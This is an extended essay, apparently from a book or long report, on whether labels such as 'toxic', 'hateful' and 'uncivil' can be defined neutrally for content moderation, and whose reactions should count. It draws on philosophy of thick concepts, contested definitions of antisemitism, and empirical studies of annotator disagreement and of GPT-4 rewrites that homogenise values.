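In 1958 the British philosopher Philippa Foot proposed that a remark is rude if it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. She argued that anyone who agrees that a remark fits this description must also agree that it is rude, whatever their values. If she is right, a classifier could detect rudeness as a matter of fact.

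Foot's critics usually reply with a word that expresses values many people reject. Suppose a dance is lewd if it is an overt sexual display. Someone can agree that a dance fits this description and see nothing bad in it. So either the description is not enough to make the dance lewd, or "lewd" does not contain a condemnation. The same goes for "rude". A protester who thinks a corrupt minister deserves no respect can admit that his own remark gave offence by showing a lack of respect, and still deny that he did anything wrong.

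John McDowell doubted that any neutral description could pick out the right cases. He imagined an outsider who can't enter into a community's moral outlook. The outsider could memorise every dance that members have called lewd but would not know which new dances they would call lewd, because only their outlook makes the cases alike. Philosophers who think description and evaluation are separable can reply with Stephan Burton's analysis, on which "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The evaluation is a distinct part of this meaning, but it helps determine which instances count.

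A trained classifier is in much the same position as McDowell's outsider, since it has to extend a word to new cases from examples. Perspective handled plain insults, which suggests that patterns in text are enough for many cases. Its early mistake over "I am a gay man" shows that such patterns can also mislead. But even a classifier that never made a mistake would not prove McDowell wrong. It would have learned from labels that people chose using their moral outlook, so it would reproduce their evaluations along with their descriptions.

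In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, Väyrynen takes a third position. He argues that people infer the evaluation a thick term conveys, and that it is not part of the term's meaning. They infer disapproval from "lewd", for example, because they know that those who use the word generally disapprove of sexual display. In a review of the book, Bedke (2014) identifies two pieces of evidence as the most important.

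The word "lewd" conveys condemnation even when nobody asserts that something is lewd. People who see nothing wrong with sexual display avoid saying "The show is lewd", but they are also uncomfortable with "The show isn't lewd" and "Is the show lewd?" If the condemnation were simply part of what the first sentence asserts, denying the sentence would remove it. Speakers can also sometimes cancel the condemnation, as in "Whether or not the show is lewd, there's nothing bad about it." Bedke finds sentences like this improper. He suspects that thick terms work more like ethnic insults, whose contempt is part of the word's conventional meaning. Kyle's *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* also defends a link between meaning and evaluation, arguing that many thick concepts entail an evaluation.

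Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested such intuitions on ordinary speakers. Willemsen reports in *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy* that they asked people how contradictory it sounds to call an act rude and then add that one is not saying anything negative. Participants found this more contradictory than taking back a hint, but less so than taking back something the words entail. They also found it easier to take back the praise in positive terms than the blame in negative ones. Neither theory had predicted these results, but Bianca Cepollaro points out in a commentary that each side can explain them away.

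Operators do not have to wait for philosophers to agree, because on all these views an ordinary reader takes "rude" as a criticism. Most commenters would find a notice absurd if it read, "We flagged your comment as toxic, but we don't mean that negatively." Researchers could use "toxic" among themselves as a technical label, but it becomes an accusation again when the commenter sees it.

Väyrynen's first piece of evidence also matters for annotators. If a form asks an atheist whether a cartoon is blasphemous, he seems to accept the standard almost as much by answering "no" as by answering "yes". He can answer more easily if the form asks whether most believers on the site would call it blasphemous. Annotators can then use the thick term without endorsing it, and people with any outlook can try to answer correctly. But their answers only predict what believers condemn.

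### Mixed claims

Statistics built on thick labels contain the same evaluation, though it is harder to see. "Toxicity on the site fell by 30% after the warnings began" looks like a plain measurement. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls claims like this mixed. A mixed claim meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
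2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement.

Her main examples come from psychology. Researchers can test the claim "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being", but first they have to decide whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, life satisfaction or good functioning, which is partly a decision about what is good for people.

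The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could avoid such commitments by separating estimating, which is judging how far something meets a given standard, from appraising, which is endorsing the standard. A researcher could thus count the comments that fit Jigsaw's definition of toxicity while thinking the definition silly. But few people would want that count. A publisher pays for a toxicity score because it wants less of something bad, and a count based on a definition it rejected would not help. Alexandrova argues that mixed claims should stay in science, under rules that guard against researchers overlooking the values in their measures or imposing those values on the people they study.

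Alexandrova's first rule is to state the value judgement openly, and her second is to check whether the finding holds under rival definitions. If a site's warnings reduced both swearing and attacks on ethnic groups, the site became less toxic whether toxicity means swearing or attacks. If swearing fell by 40% but the attacks continued, the claim is true only under the first definition. Alexandrova gives a real example from Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that a high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not how they feel from day to day, so whether money brings well-being depends on the measure.

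The third rule applies when rival definitions give different results. Alexandrova would then put the choice to a public deliberation that includes experts, the people who will use the findings and a representative sample of those affected. Her closest example is a consultation between 2010 and 2012, in which Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public what a measure of national well-being should contain. She concedes that such exercises are expensive and may not work.

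Research with Perspective has often broken even the first rule. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that it measures something else. They cite a test in which other researchers compared the score with human coders' judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the uncivil tweets and rarely flags the others.

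### Rudeness, offence, hate and harm

Such confusions are easy to make because people use "toxic" to mean at least four things. Rudeness is a breach of manners. Offence is a reaction in the reader. Hate, in the sense relevant to moderation, is an attack on people for belonging to a group. Harm is damage to someone's interests, such as their safety or their job.

Rudeness, harm and prejudice can each occur without the others. "Shut up, you idiot" is rude but not hateful. A polite post that gives a stranger's home address may do great harm. A manager who writes "Asian staff are naturally good with numbers, so put her in accounts" may offend nobody on the thread, although he has applied a racial stereotype to a colleague.

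Cercas Curry and colleagues would count the manager's remark as racist because of the stereotype, whether or not anyone is offended. They object that when annotators disagree about whether a statement is sexist, researchers who build hate speech detectors often conclude that sexism is subjective and that every annotator's view is valid. Treating every view as valid makes sense for a question such as whether a film review sounds cheerful, but for sexism it gives equal standing to the annotator who recognises a stereotype and the one who believes it.

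They explain the disagreement differently. Some annotators lack the experience to notice a stereotype, and some recognise it but do not want to label a statement they agree with, because that would make them sexist too. Others miss stereotypes that sound kind, such as "women need to be protected", or that appeal to the authority of biology. Disagreement that comes from wrong labels like these does not show that sexism is subjective.

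The argument works against the idea that a label is correct just because an annotator chose it. Cercas Curry and colleagues appeal instead to the norms of a culture at a particular time, but that standard is less secure. A culture may not agree on an answer, and when it does, the answer may be bad. In a town in 1900 where nearly everyone thought women unfit to vote, that opinion would not have counted as sexist under the prevailing norms, and the few suffragists there would have been mistaken about the meaning of the word. Researchers could avoid this result by cataloguing stereotypes without asking what the culture thinks of them, but they would then need a separate reason to condemn them. Most people would also hesitate to call "women need to be protected" hate speech, because calling a statement hateful means blaming the speaker for more than relying on a stereotype.

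In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a reason to condemn hate speech. He distinguishes offence, which is a feeling, from an attack on dignity, a person's standing as an equal member of society. A Muslim father walking with his children past a poster that tells Muslims to get out may feel little because he has seen so many. The poster still weakens his assurance that he can work, shop and send his children to school like anybody else, and it shows people who share the hatred that they are not alone. Waldron thinks the law may protect this assurance but should not protect anyone from being offended.

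Attacking a belief is different from attacking the people who hold it. "Your prophet was a fraud" may hurt believers deeply without attacking their standing as citizens. "Muslims should not be allowed to vote" attacks that standing, even when said politely. A system that ranks statements by how much hurt it predicts might wrongly rate the first as worse.

The distinction helps less with a sentence such as "Same-sex couples should not be allowed to marry." Many people who write it mean to defend an institution, and many gay readers take it as a denial that they are equal citizens. To choose between these readings, an operator must decide whether equal standing includes the right to marry, which is what the two sides disagree about. Waldron's view also rests on a claim about effects. A single comment may do little to weaken the assurance of people whom the law and most of their neighbours protect,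 even if a thousand may weaken it a lot.

### Defining the label by what readers do

Part of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, "likely to make people leave a discussion", might avoid these disputes, because leaving is behaviour that researchers can count. A developer could keep only this part and drop "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable".

A label based only on whether a comment drives people away would catch the wrong comments. A 2,000-word post about pension rules can make people leave a thread, and so can a spoiler in a discussion of a new film. A patient correction with sources may drive away a man who believes that the moon landings were fake. Few people would call these comments toxic. To exclude them, the developer would have to specify that the comment must drive people away by being nasty, which is an evaluation.

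Nastiness doesn't reliably drive people away, either. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension on their computers. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random part of the group for six weeks, without telling them. It hid everything that Detoxify, a free classifier, scored above 0.3, which was about 7% of what the platforms would have shown.

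Hiding toxic comments reduced the time users spent on Facebook by 9% and on YouTube by 7%, the opposite of what we would expect if toxic comments made people leave. On Twitter, time did not change significantly, but people opened the site less often. Some of the lost time went to sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. The average toxicity of users' own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

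A second experiment, a survey of 4,120 people, suggests that curiosity partly explains this. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments underneath. The researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts in future. They seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but swearing made no real difference to the amount, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining than a cleaner version. People can therefore spend more time on posts that make them worse off.

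The study shows that toxicity does not make everyone leave, so leaving cannot define the label for everyone. It does not rule out that toxicity drives some people away, because anyone whom abuse had already driven off these platforms was not there to take part. A developer might choose a narrower behaviour, for example that members of the group under discussion stop posting. This is a better measure of something that matters, but choosing it means deciding whose departure matters most.

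### One sentence about Israel under three definitions

A developer who gives up on defining a label by behaviour has to define it in words, and for some labels the definition is itself politically contested. For example, an operator may want to know whether this comment is antisemitic: "The State of Israel is a racist project, and a single state with equal rights for Jews and Palestinians should replace it."

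The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted the best-known definition of antisemitism in 2016, and dozens of governments have endorsed it. It describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews", and adds eleven examples that could count, depending on the context. One is denying the Jewish people their right to self-determination, for instance by "claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor". This definition gives a moderator good but not conclusive grounds to flag the comment, since whether an example counts depends on context.

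A group of scholars published the Jerusalem Declaration in 2021 as an alternative. It defines antisemitism as discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews. Its guidelines say it is not antisemitic on its face to oppose Zionism, to criticise Israel's founding principles with evidence, or to support any arrangement that gives full equality to everyone between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean. The same moderator would leave the comment up unless something else showed hostility to Jews.

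The Nexus Document, a third text, also from 2021, says that opposing Zionism or Israel is not antisemitic in itself, but that it is antisemitic to treat Israel badly because one thinks Jews alone should be denied self-determination. The label then depends on whether the commenter objects to every state built around one people or only to the Jewish one, which is rarely clear from a single comment.

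All three texts condemn antisemitism, but they differ over what the word should cover, for moral and historical reasons. Many Jews see Israel as a refuge that the Holocaust proved necessary, and think that a demand to abolish the world's only Jewish state singles Jews out. Many Palestinians see the founding of Israel as the event that dispossessed their families, and think that a definition that classifies calling it racist as hateful forbids them to describe their own past.

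The definition's purpose matters too. Kenneth Stern, the main drafter of the text on which IHRA based its definition, has said he wrote it to help people collect comparable data on antisemitism. He objects when universities use it to police speech. A rule that flags too much may be acceptable for tracking trends, since researchers can review the doubtful cases, but unacceptable as a ground for deleting comments.

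Alexandrova's rules help here. "Jews secretly control the banks" is antisemitic under all three definitions, and "Israel should withdraw from the West Bank" is antisemitic under none, so an operator can label comments like these without choosing among the definitions. To label the comment about a single state, the operator has to choose one and should name it. If a policy prompt says only "flag antisemitic comments", the definition applied depends on the language model, and neither the operator nor the comment's author learns which one it was.

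An operator can also change a definition while keeping the word. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, revised its rules on "hateful conduct". The rules forbid insulting people's mental characteristics on the basis of a protected trait such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The revision exempted allegations of "mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate about transgender people and homosexuality. After the change, users could say "Gay people are mentally ill" but still could not say the same about Catholics.

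Meta said that its old restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender were out of touch with mainstream discourse, and that people should be able to say on its platforms what politicians say in Congress. This is a serious argument for letting users debate laws about gender, but a weak one for the exception, because people can oppose any such law without calling anyone mentally ill. The exception also makes the verdict on the same insult depend on its target. And if Meta's count of hateful posts fell after the revision in January 2025, readers could not tell from the count alone whether the drop came from less abuse or from a narrower definition of "hateful".

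### Civility and whose style it favours

Researchers also disagree about what "uncivil" means, though it might seem a safer label than "hateful" or "antisemitic" because it concerns how people argue rather than what they conclude. Carstens and Friess (2024), in *AI Within Online Discussions*, compare several definitions. Kevin Coe and colleagues count a comment as uncivil if its tone is unnecessarily disrespectful, and they include vulgar language. Zizi Papacharissi warns that this definition would stifle heated debate. She reserves the word for behaviour that threatens democracy, especially attacks on social groups.

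The comment "That's bullshit, minister, and you know it" is clearly uncivil by Coe's definition but merely rude by Papacharissi's. "With great respect, people of that faith are not suited to voting" is uncivil by Papacharissi's definition but might pass as civil under Coe's because of its polite tone.

Carstens and Friess argue that developers have mostly followed the first approach, because rude words are easier for programs to detect than contempt in good prose. They think such tools risk shutting out minority voices and favouring more educated people. They similarly criticise programs that look for rational argument, which often discard stories and questions as non-arguments. A tenant who describes the mould in her child's bedroom has given a reason for better housing laws, but such a program may not recognise it. In their view, a developer who can foresee these effects but checks only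 for biased data is objectionably indifferent to the people affected.

*NLP as language ideology* (Chronis, 2026) traces the preference to how researchers and companies describe toxicity. They associate healthy speech with reason and information, and toxic speech with emotion. So they design programs that "detoxify" a sentence to preserve its information, and neglect what else the sentence does, such as expressing anger or showing which group the speaker belongs to. Justice Harlan made much the same point about Cohen's jacket when he wrote that words convey emotion as well as ideas.

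The charge is strongest against word lists and tone scores. It does not show that every rule of civility is partisan, because people of all outlooks write rudely and politely. A rule against swearing burdens angry people, and which side is angrier depends on the issue and who is in power.

The political theorist Teresa Bejan accepts that people have often used accusations of incivility to silence dissenters, but she still defends a minimal version of civility. In *Mere Civility* (2017) she finds it in Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, who thought most of his neighbours were damned and told them so. Williams attacked the Quakers in print and in public debate, but he defended their freedom to live and worship in Rhode Island after Massachusetts had hanged four of them. Bejan describes mere civility as whatever conduct allows people who despise each other's opinions to go on living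 and arguing together, and it does not require them to admire each other or speak pleasantly.

An operator could turn Bejan's standard into a policy prompt that flags threats, pile-ons and attempts to stop someone from taking part, and ignores sarcasm, swearing and scorn for ideas. This rule is compatible with more outlooks than a rule of politeness, because people need to agree only that opponents should be able to keep arguing. Some people reject even that. A refugee, for example, may see no value in further debate about whether she should be deported. Others will find the minimum too low and leave a thread that permits so much contempt. The standard reduces the number of contested judgements, but someone still has to decide where the minimum lies.

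### When a machine makes a comment "constructive"

Some tools go beyond labelling and offer the author a more polite version of their text. In principle, the author keeps the opinion and changes only the wording. In *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2026) tested whether that happens.

The researchers showed 234 people, half in India and half in the United States, hostile Reddit discussions about same-sex marriage or Islam and asked them to reply with a comment. They told about half of the participants to write constructively, but this made no measurable difference to features such as length, politeness and words that signal reasoning. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, then rewrote every comment to be respectful, fact-based, balanced and thoughtful, qualities drawn from participants' own definitions of "constructive".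 The prompt also included the commenter's position on the issue. Another 51 people rewrote their own comments with the model, using instructions they chose themselves. This produced 336 pairs of originals and rewrites.

The researchers divided the comments into segments and recorded which value each segment expressed, using a standard list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. GPT-4 made the first attempt at this, and two of the researchers checked and corrected it. Five values changed significantly:

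| Value | Share in originals | Share in rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism (equality, tolerance) | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| Benevolence (others' welfare) | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Security (social order, stability) | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The change was greatest for opponents of same-sex marriage. In their comments, the share of segments expressing tradition fell from 30% to 9%, and the share expressing universalism rose from 17% to 45%. When the rewriting altered the values in a comment against same-sex marriage or Islam, it also moved the opinion towards neutrality or support in 91% of cases. One Indian participant wrote that gay marriage should not be legal because it would harm the country's culture. In GPT-4's version, legalising it would not necessarily affect the culture and would merely extend legal rights to all citizens. The rewriting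 did not turn supporters' comments into opposing ones.

In the last stage, 180 new participants read original comments paired with rewrites and chose the version in each pair that was closer to their values. The comments came from people in their own country who shared their stance, and participants did not know how the researchers had produced either version. Overall, they chose the rewrite about 60% of the time. But Americans who supported same-sex marriage chose the rewrite 68% of the time, while American opponents chose the original 57% of the time. On Islam, American supporters chose the rewrite 75% of the time, and American opponents chose the original 53% of the time. Indians divided similarly on same-sex marriage, though less sharply. The rewrites thus matched the values of people who already sympathised with gay people and Muslims.

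Newer models may do better than GPT-4. The study also doesn't establish whether the model was reacting to conservative values or to hostility towards a group, because the conservative comments in both discussions criticised a minority. A discussion that invited hostile comments about evangelical Christians or the police would help to tell these apart.

Someone can oppose same-sex marriage civilly, and the results do not show otherwise. One Indian participant, explaining his choices to the researchers, wrote that same-sex couples should be free to live together but that marriage is a union of a man and a woman. He was courteous, gave reasons and kept his opinion, whereas GPT-4 often failed to preserve other people's opinions in its rewrites. A site that offers rewrites can therefore require them to preserve the author's conclusion, and can check this by comparing each rewrite with the original,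 without deciding who is right about marriage.

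## Whose reactions count

Someone must decide who the "others" are before a system can score a comment on "how this will feel to others", and choosing a different group can reverse the verdict.

### One comment, three totals

Suppose that 70% of a site's raters belong to group A and 30% to group B. Someone posts a comment about group B that 30% of the raters in group A and 80% of those in group B find hurtful. The site hides any comment that at least half of "others" find hurtful.

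| Whose reactions count | Calculation | Share hurt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters, pooled | 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 80% | 45% | keep |
| Both groups equally | 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% | 55% | hide |
| Only the target group | 80% | 80% | hide |

If group B's reactions get a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, the combined share is 30% + *w* × 50%, which reaches the 50% threshold when *w* is 0.4. The site could publish the 30% and the 80% without choosing a weight. It needs a weight only to combine the two figures into one verdict, and it can't find the right weight by surveying people's feelings further.

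Pooling all raters' judgments counts each rater once. This is a good reason to pool them if the raters resemble the people who will read the comment, but the make-up of a paid pool depends mostly on who signs up for the work. If groups react differently and their shares of the pool don't match their shares of the site's readers, the pooled result misrepresents the readers' reactions. Even when the shares match, the larger group can outvote the smaller one on every comment about the smaller one.

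Equal weighting treats the groups, not the individuals, as the parties to the dispute, much as the US Senate gives small states as many seats as large ones. A site might choose it because it wants both groups to be able to take part, but each rater in group B then counts 2.3 times as much as each rater in group A. The result also depends on how the site divides raters into groups. If it splits group A into men and women, and 30% of each find the comment hurtful, equal weighting of the three groups gives 47%, and the comment stays up even though no rater's reaction has changed.

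A system might count only the target group's reactions because its members bear most of the harm and may recognise a coded insult that outsiders miss. American trademark examiners applied a version of this rule to the band name The Slants. The rule is less attractive when the target is powerful, because managers alone would then decide whether accusations against managers are hurtful. It also requires deciding which groups count. "Anyone who backs this bill is a bigot" targets the bill's supporters, but a site that recognises only ethnic and religious groups would give them no special say, even if it gave immigrants a special say over those supporters' insults.

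### What happens when the raters change

Soon after Perspective's launch, researchers began to test how the choice of raters affected toxicity classifiers. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ten crowd-workers had rated each comment for toxicity, and about 56% of the workers were men and 29% were women. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then compared each classifier's ratings of new comments with those given by men and by women.

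Classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women did. Classifiers trained on women's ratings caught 47% and 43%, respectively. Whose ratings the classifiers learned from therefore mattered less than whose ratings they had to match. The gaps are small, and Binns and colleagues chose gender for convenience and did not claim to have found anything general about men and women. They concluded that no classifier can be neutral, because people will always contest the limits of acceptable speech, and that no formula determines how much each viewpoint must count. The experiment gives only modest support to the first conclusion. The second does not depend on the experiment, as the arithmetic about groups A and B shows.

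A much larger study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, compared Perspective's scores with ratings from 17,280 Americans. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or the message board 4chan, and five people rated each comment. The median rating was "moderately toxic" or worse for only about half of the comments that Perspective scored 0.9 or higher, and for 37% of those it scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although all five raters found it harmless. Of 100 comments that Perspective had rated far more harshly than people did, 82 contained swearing that participants did not mind.

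The same study measured which people are more likely to call comments toxic when their other characteristics are equal. Being LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds by 1.64, having been a target of abuse by 1.48, and considering religion very important rather than unimportant by 1.84. So if a rater who considers religion unimportant has a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar rater who considers it very important has a 44% chance. Conservatives and liberals hardly differed. Since LGBTQ+ people and very religious people often disagree about marriage and sexuality, a site can't assume that giving more weight to raters who readily call comments toxic will favour one side.

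Averages like these can conceal differences over particular kinds of speech. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences in *Annotators with Attitudes* by measuring what raters believe. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questionnaires about free speech, tradition, race and other subjects. Five posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", were prejudiced against Black people but contained no swearing. Five were in African-American English, and five contained swear words that insulted nobody. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rating each post.

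In both studies, raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive. Conservative raters were more likely to call posts in African-American English racist, and raters attached to tradition took more offence at swearing. Race explained less than these attitudes did. Black and white raters both found the anti-Black posts offensive, Black raters only slightly more so (averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5). The two groups did not differ in how offensive they found the posts in African-American English.

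Sap and colleagues also ran the 571 posts through Perspective. Its scores for the anti-Black posts correlated slightly more strongly with the racism ratings given by people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by other people (0.17). The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers called this part of their work a pilot.

These findings make a demographically balanced pool of raters seem less adequate. A site could recruit Black and white raters, conservatives and liberals, in exact proportion, and its labels would still depend on how many of them held racist beliefs. If the site keeps those raters, their indifference can lower a racist post's score, but to exclude them it has to judge their outlook, as it did with the racists who objected to the married couple.

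### Insiders and outsiders

Some researchers give priority to the reactions of people in the group that a comment is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built to support this approach, with 6,822 posts about eight groups that are often targets of abuse, including Jewish people, Muslims and women. A language model wrote the posts for an earlier project, and another model added an invented conversation around nearly two-thirds of them. Three members of the target group and three outsiders, all living in the United States, rated each post.

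Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but they rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. For posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, outsiders' toxicity ratings were lower than insiders' about as often as they were higher. So a site that switched from outsiders' ratings to insiders' would probably hide more comments about Asian people and fewer about women.

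The raters' task helps explain the results. They had to say how toxic a post would be to the target group, so outsiders were predicting other people's reactions. An outsider who flags a joke about women that most women find harmless has predicted wrongly, perhaps out of kindness. Insiders were partly predicting too, since a woman answering for women in general has to guess what other women think.

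Suvarna and colleagues argue that insiders' ratings should be the standard for detecting toxicity. They trained one language model in three ways and checked how often each version matched insiders' verdicts on 669 new posts. The model matched them 75.2% of the time when trained on insiders' ratings, 74.9% when trained on a majority vote of everyone, and 72.3% when trained on outsiders' ratings. The first two figures differ by about two posts. The test also can't show that insiders are the right people to ask, because its measure of success is agreement with insiders.

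Among existing tools, Perspective agreed with insiders on 58.6% of the posts, and OpenAI's moderation service agreed with them on 63.6%. A program that never flagged anything would have agreed with insiders roughly 60% of the time, because about 40% of the posts counted as toxic.

### Disagreement inside a community

A site that considers only insiders' reactions still has to decide what to do when insiders disagree. A good test is reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the insulted group now use among themselves with pride or affection.

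Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. For each word, they took 100 posts containing it from Twitter and older datasets, and asked six to nine members of the relevant community to annotate them. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first imagining that a member of their community had written it and then that an outsider had.

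The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Across all the questions, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Annotators agreed most on whether the word was derogatory in a post, but even there alpha never exceeded 0.33. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because alpha can be close to zero even when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

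Annotators disagreed partly because they read the same words differently. One took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to the singer Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense, and they gave it opposite labels. Interviews with seven annotators suggested that upbringing and personal experience of the words mattered too.

The annotators' verdicts also changed with the author they imagined, and Perspective has no information about the author. For posts with the n-word, Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report the post. The average gap was 0.42 when the annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. Perspective therefore scored every such post roughly as these annotators would if an outsider had written it. For the f-slur, one of the largest gaps was for a post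 about smoking that used the word as British slang for cigarettes.

Only 21 people annotated the posts. The researchers recruited them through networks for people who work in AI, such as Queer in AI, and do not claim that the results hold for whole communities. The study therefore doesn't measure how common each opinion is among gay or Black Americans. But people with similar jobs and a shared identity still disagreed, which casts doubt on the idea that any few members can speak for a whole community.

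In the example of groups A and B, one in five members of group B did not find the comment hurtful. If the comment contained a reclaimed word, those members might include the people who use it. A site that hid the comment out of respect for group B would then be silencing some of its members.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

A sceptic might argue that raters disagree mainly because they are careless or confused, and that a better-run project would find one right answer for each comment. There is evidence of carelessness. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

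But random mistakes can't create a difference between groups. Suppose that raters in both groups are equally careless and press the wrong button in 15% of cases. Someone who rated the same comment twice would then contradict himself about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), as in the finding. The share of raters who say that a comment is hurtful would be

observed share = 0.85 × true share + 0.15 × (1 − true share)

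If the observed shares were 30% in group A and 80% in group B, the true shares would be about 21% and 93%. Random mistakes pull both groups towards 50%, which hides part of the difference between them. After correction, pooling the groups gives 43% and weighting them equally gives 57%, so the site still has to choose between the two methods.

Unclear instructions are a more serious possibility, because different groups may understand the same instruction differently. Before its main survey, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* asked people how they recognise a toxic comment. About 60% mentioned insults, a third mentioned attacks on identity and a fifth mentioned swearing. In the main survey, all five raters gave identical reasons for only 0.4% of the comments they all called toxic.

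In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate disagreements caused by misunderstandings, unclear rules and real differences in values. They used data from 123 people who had judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe in 350 conversations. For each person, they fitted a short set of rules that reproduced the ratings as closely as possible. One rule might be "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". They then compared people's rules with each other and with rules fitted to experts' ratings.

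Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were asked to judge only the chatbot. Better instructions would fix this. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject after a harmful remark instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had rated such replies safe, but the instructions did not cover them, so neither group had misread the instructions.

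Ratings also differed by the raters' backgrounds. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough. Raters with a college education considered this unsafe, perhaps because it could pass for medical advice, while those with a high-school education or less considered it safe. Most demographic groups had some rules of their own for objecting to replies that the majority had rated safe, and a majority vote would erase these objections.

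Rules inferred from ratings are only a guess at what people were thinking, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell an unclear rule from a difference in values. Their example is a ban on "offensive language" that does not say whether someone may quote it to teach. An operator can remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence, but doing so will favor some raters' views over others'.

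Replacing human raters with language models does not solve the problem, because models also disagree with each other. Oesterling and colleagues asked five models to judge the safety of answers about drugs and weapons, and every pair of models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the answers. An operator who relies on a policy prompt is therefore also choosing a rater when they choose a model, even if they choose it only for its price.

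Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, asked how much disagreement they could trace to particular groups. They looked for polarisation, where ratings cluster at two separate points on the scale. If women's ratings cluster around one point and men's around another, gender accounts for the split. In four datasets, they compared polarisation within real groups with polarisation within random groups of the same size.

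Ethnicity accounted for some of the polarisation in three of the datasets and gender in at least two, so the disagreement was not all random. But most of the effects were small. On a scale from −1 to 1, the figures for men and women in one large dataset were within 0.03 of zero. For the comments from *Designing Toxic Content Classification*, the figure for Black raters was about 0.2.

For some comments, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos could find no grouping of the raters, real or imaginary, that removed the polarisation. These comments had only five or six raters each, and the researchers suspect that the people who would have explained the split were not among them. They estimate that about 20 raters per comment would be enough for reliable results. With only five, chance has a large effect on the result. If 45% of all raters find a comment hurtful, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will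 call it hurtful about 41% of the time.

Much of the remaining disagreement is between individuals. *Designing Toxic Content Classification* tested how well Perspective's scores could predict which comments people personally wanted to see. A single threshold for everyone was right 37% of the time. Separate thresholds for age groups, the most useful of the group divisions, raised this to at most 44%, and a separate threshold for each person raised it to 68%. The 68% is probably too high, because each personal threshold was based on only 20 ratings, but the ranking of the three approaches is plausible. Xu and Jurgens likewise caution that a group's average poorly predicts what any one member will say.

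The groups that disagree most can also differ from one item to the next. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, used about 82,000 ratings to predict how Americans of different parties, sexes and other identities would react to political images. The identity that divided viewers most varied from image to image. The same may well be true of comments, and if so, an operator who fixes the groups in advance will miss some of the disagreements.

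People agree much more on clear cases. In another pilot for *Designing Toxic Content Classification*, 200 participants rated 800 comments spread evenly across Perspective's range. Agreement was 90% for comments scoring below 0.1 and 80% for those above 0.9, but only 65% to 68% for those between 0.5 and 0.8. In *ModelCitizens*, insiders and outsiders reached the same verdict on 72.5% of the posts, even though every post was about a group that attracts abuse. If a comment hurts 70% of group A and 90% of group B, every way of weighting the two groups puts it above the 50% threshold, so an operator can act on it without deciding whose reactions count.

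### Choosing a jury

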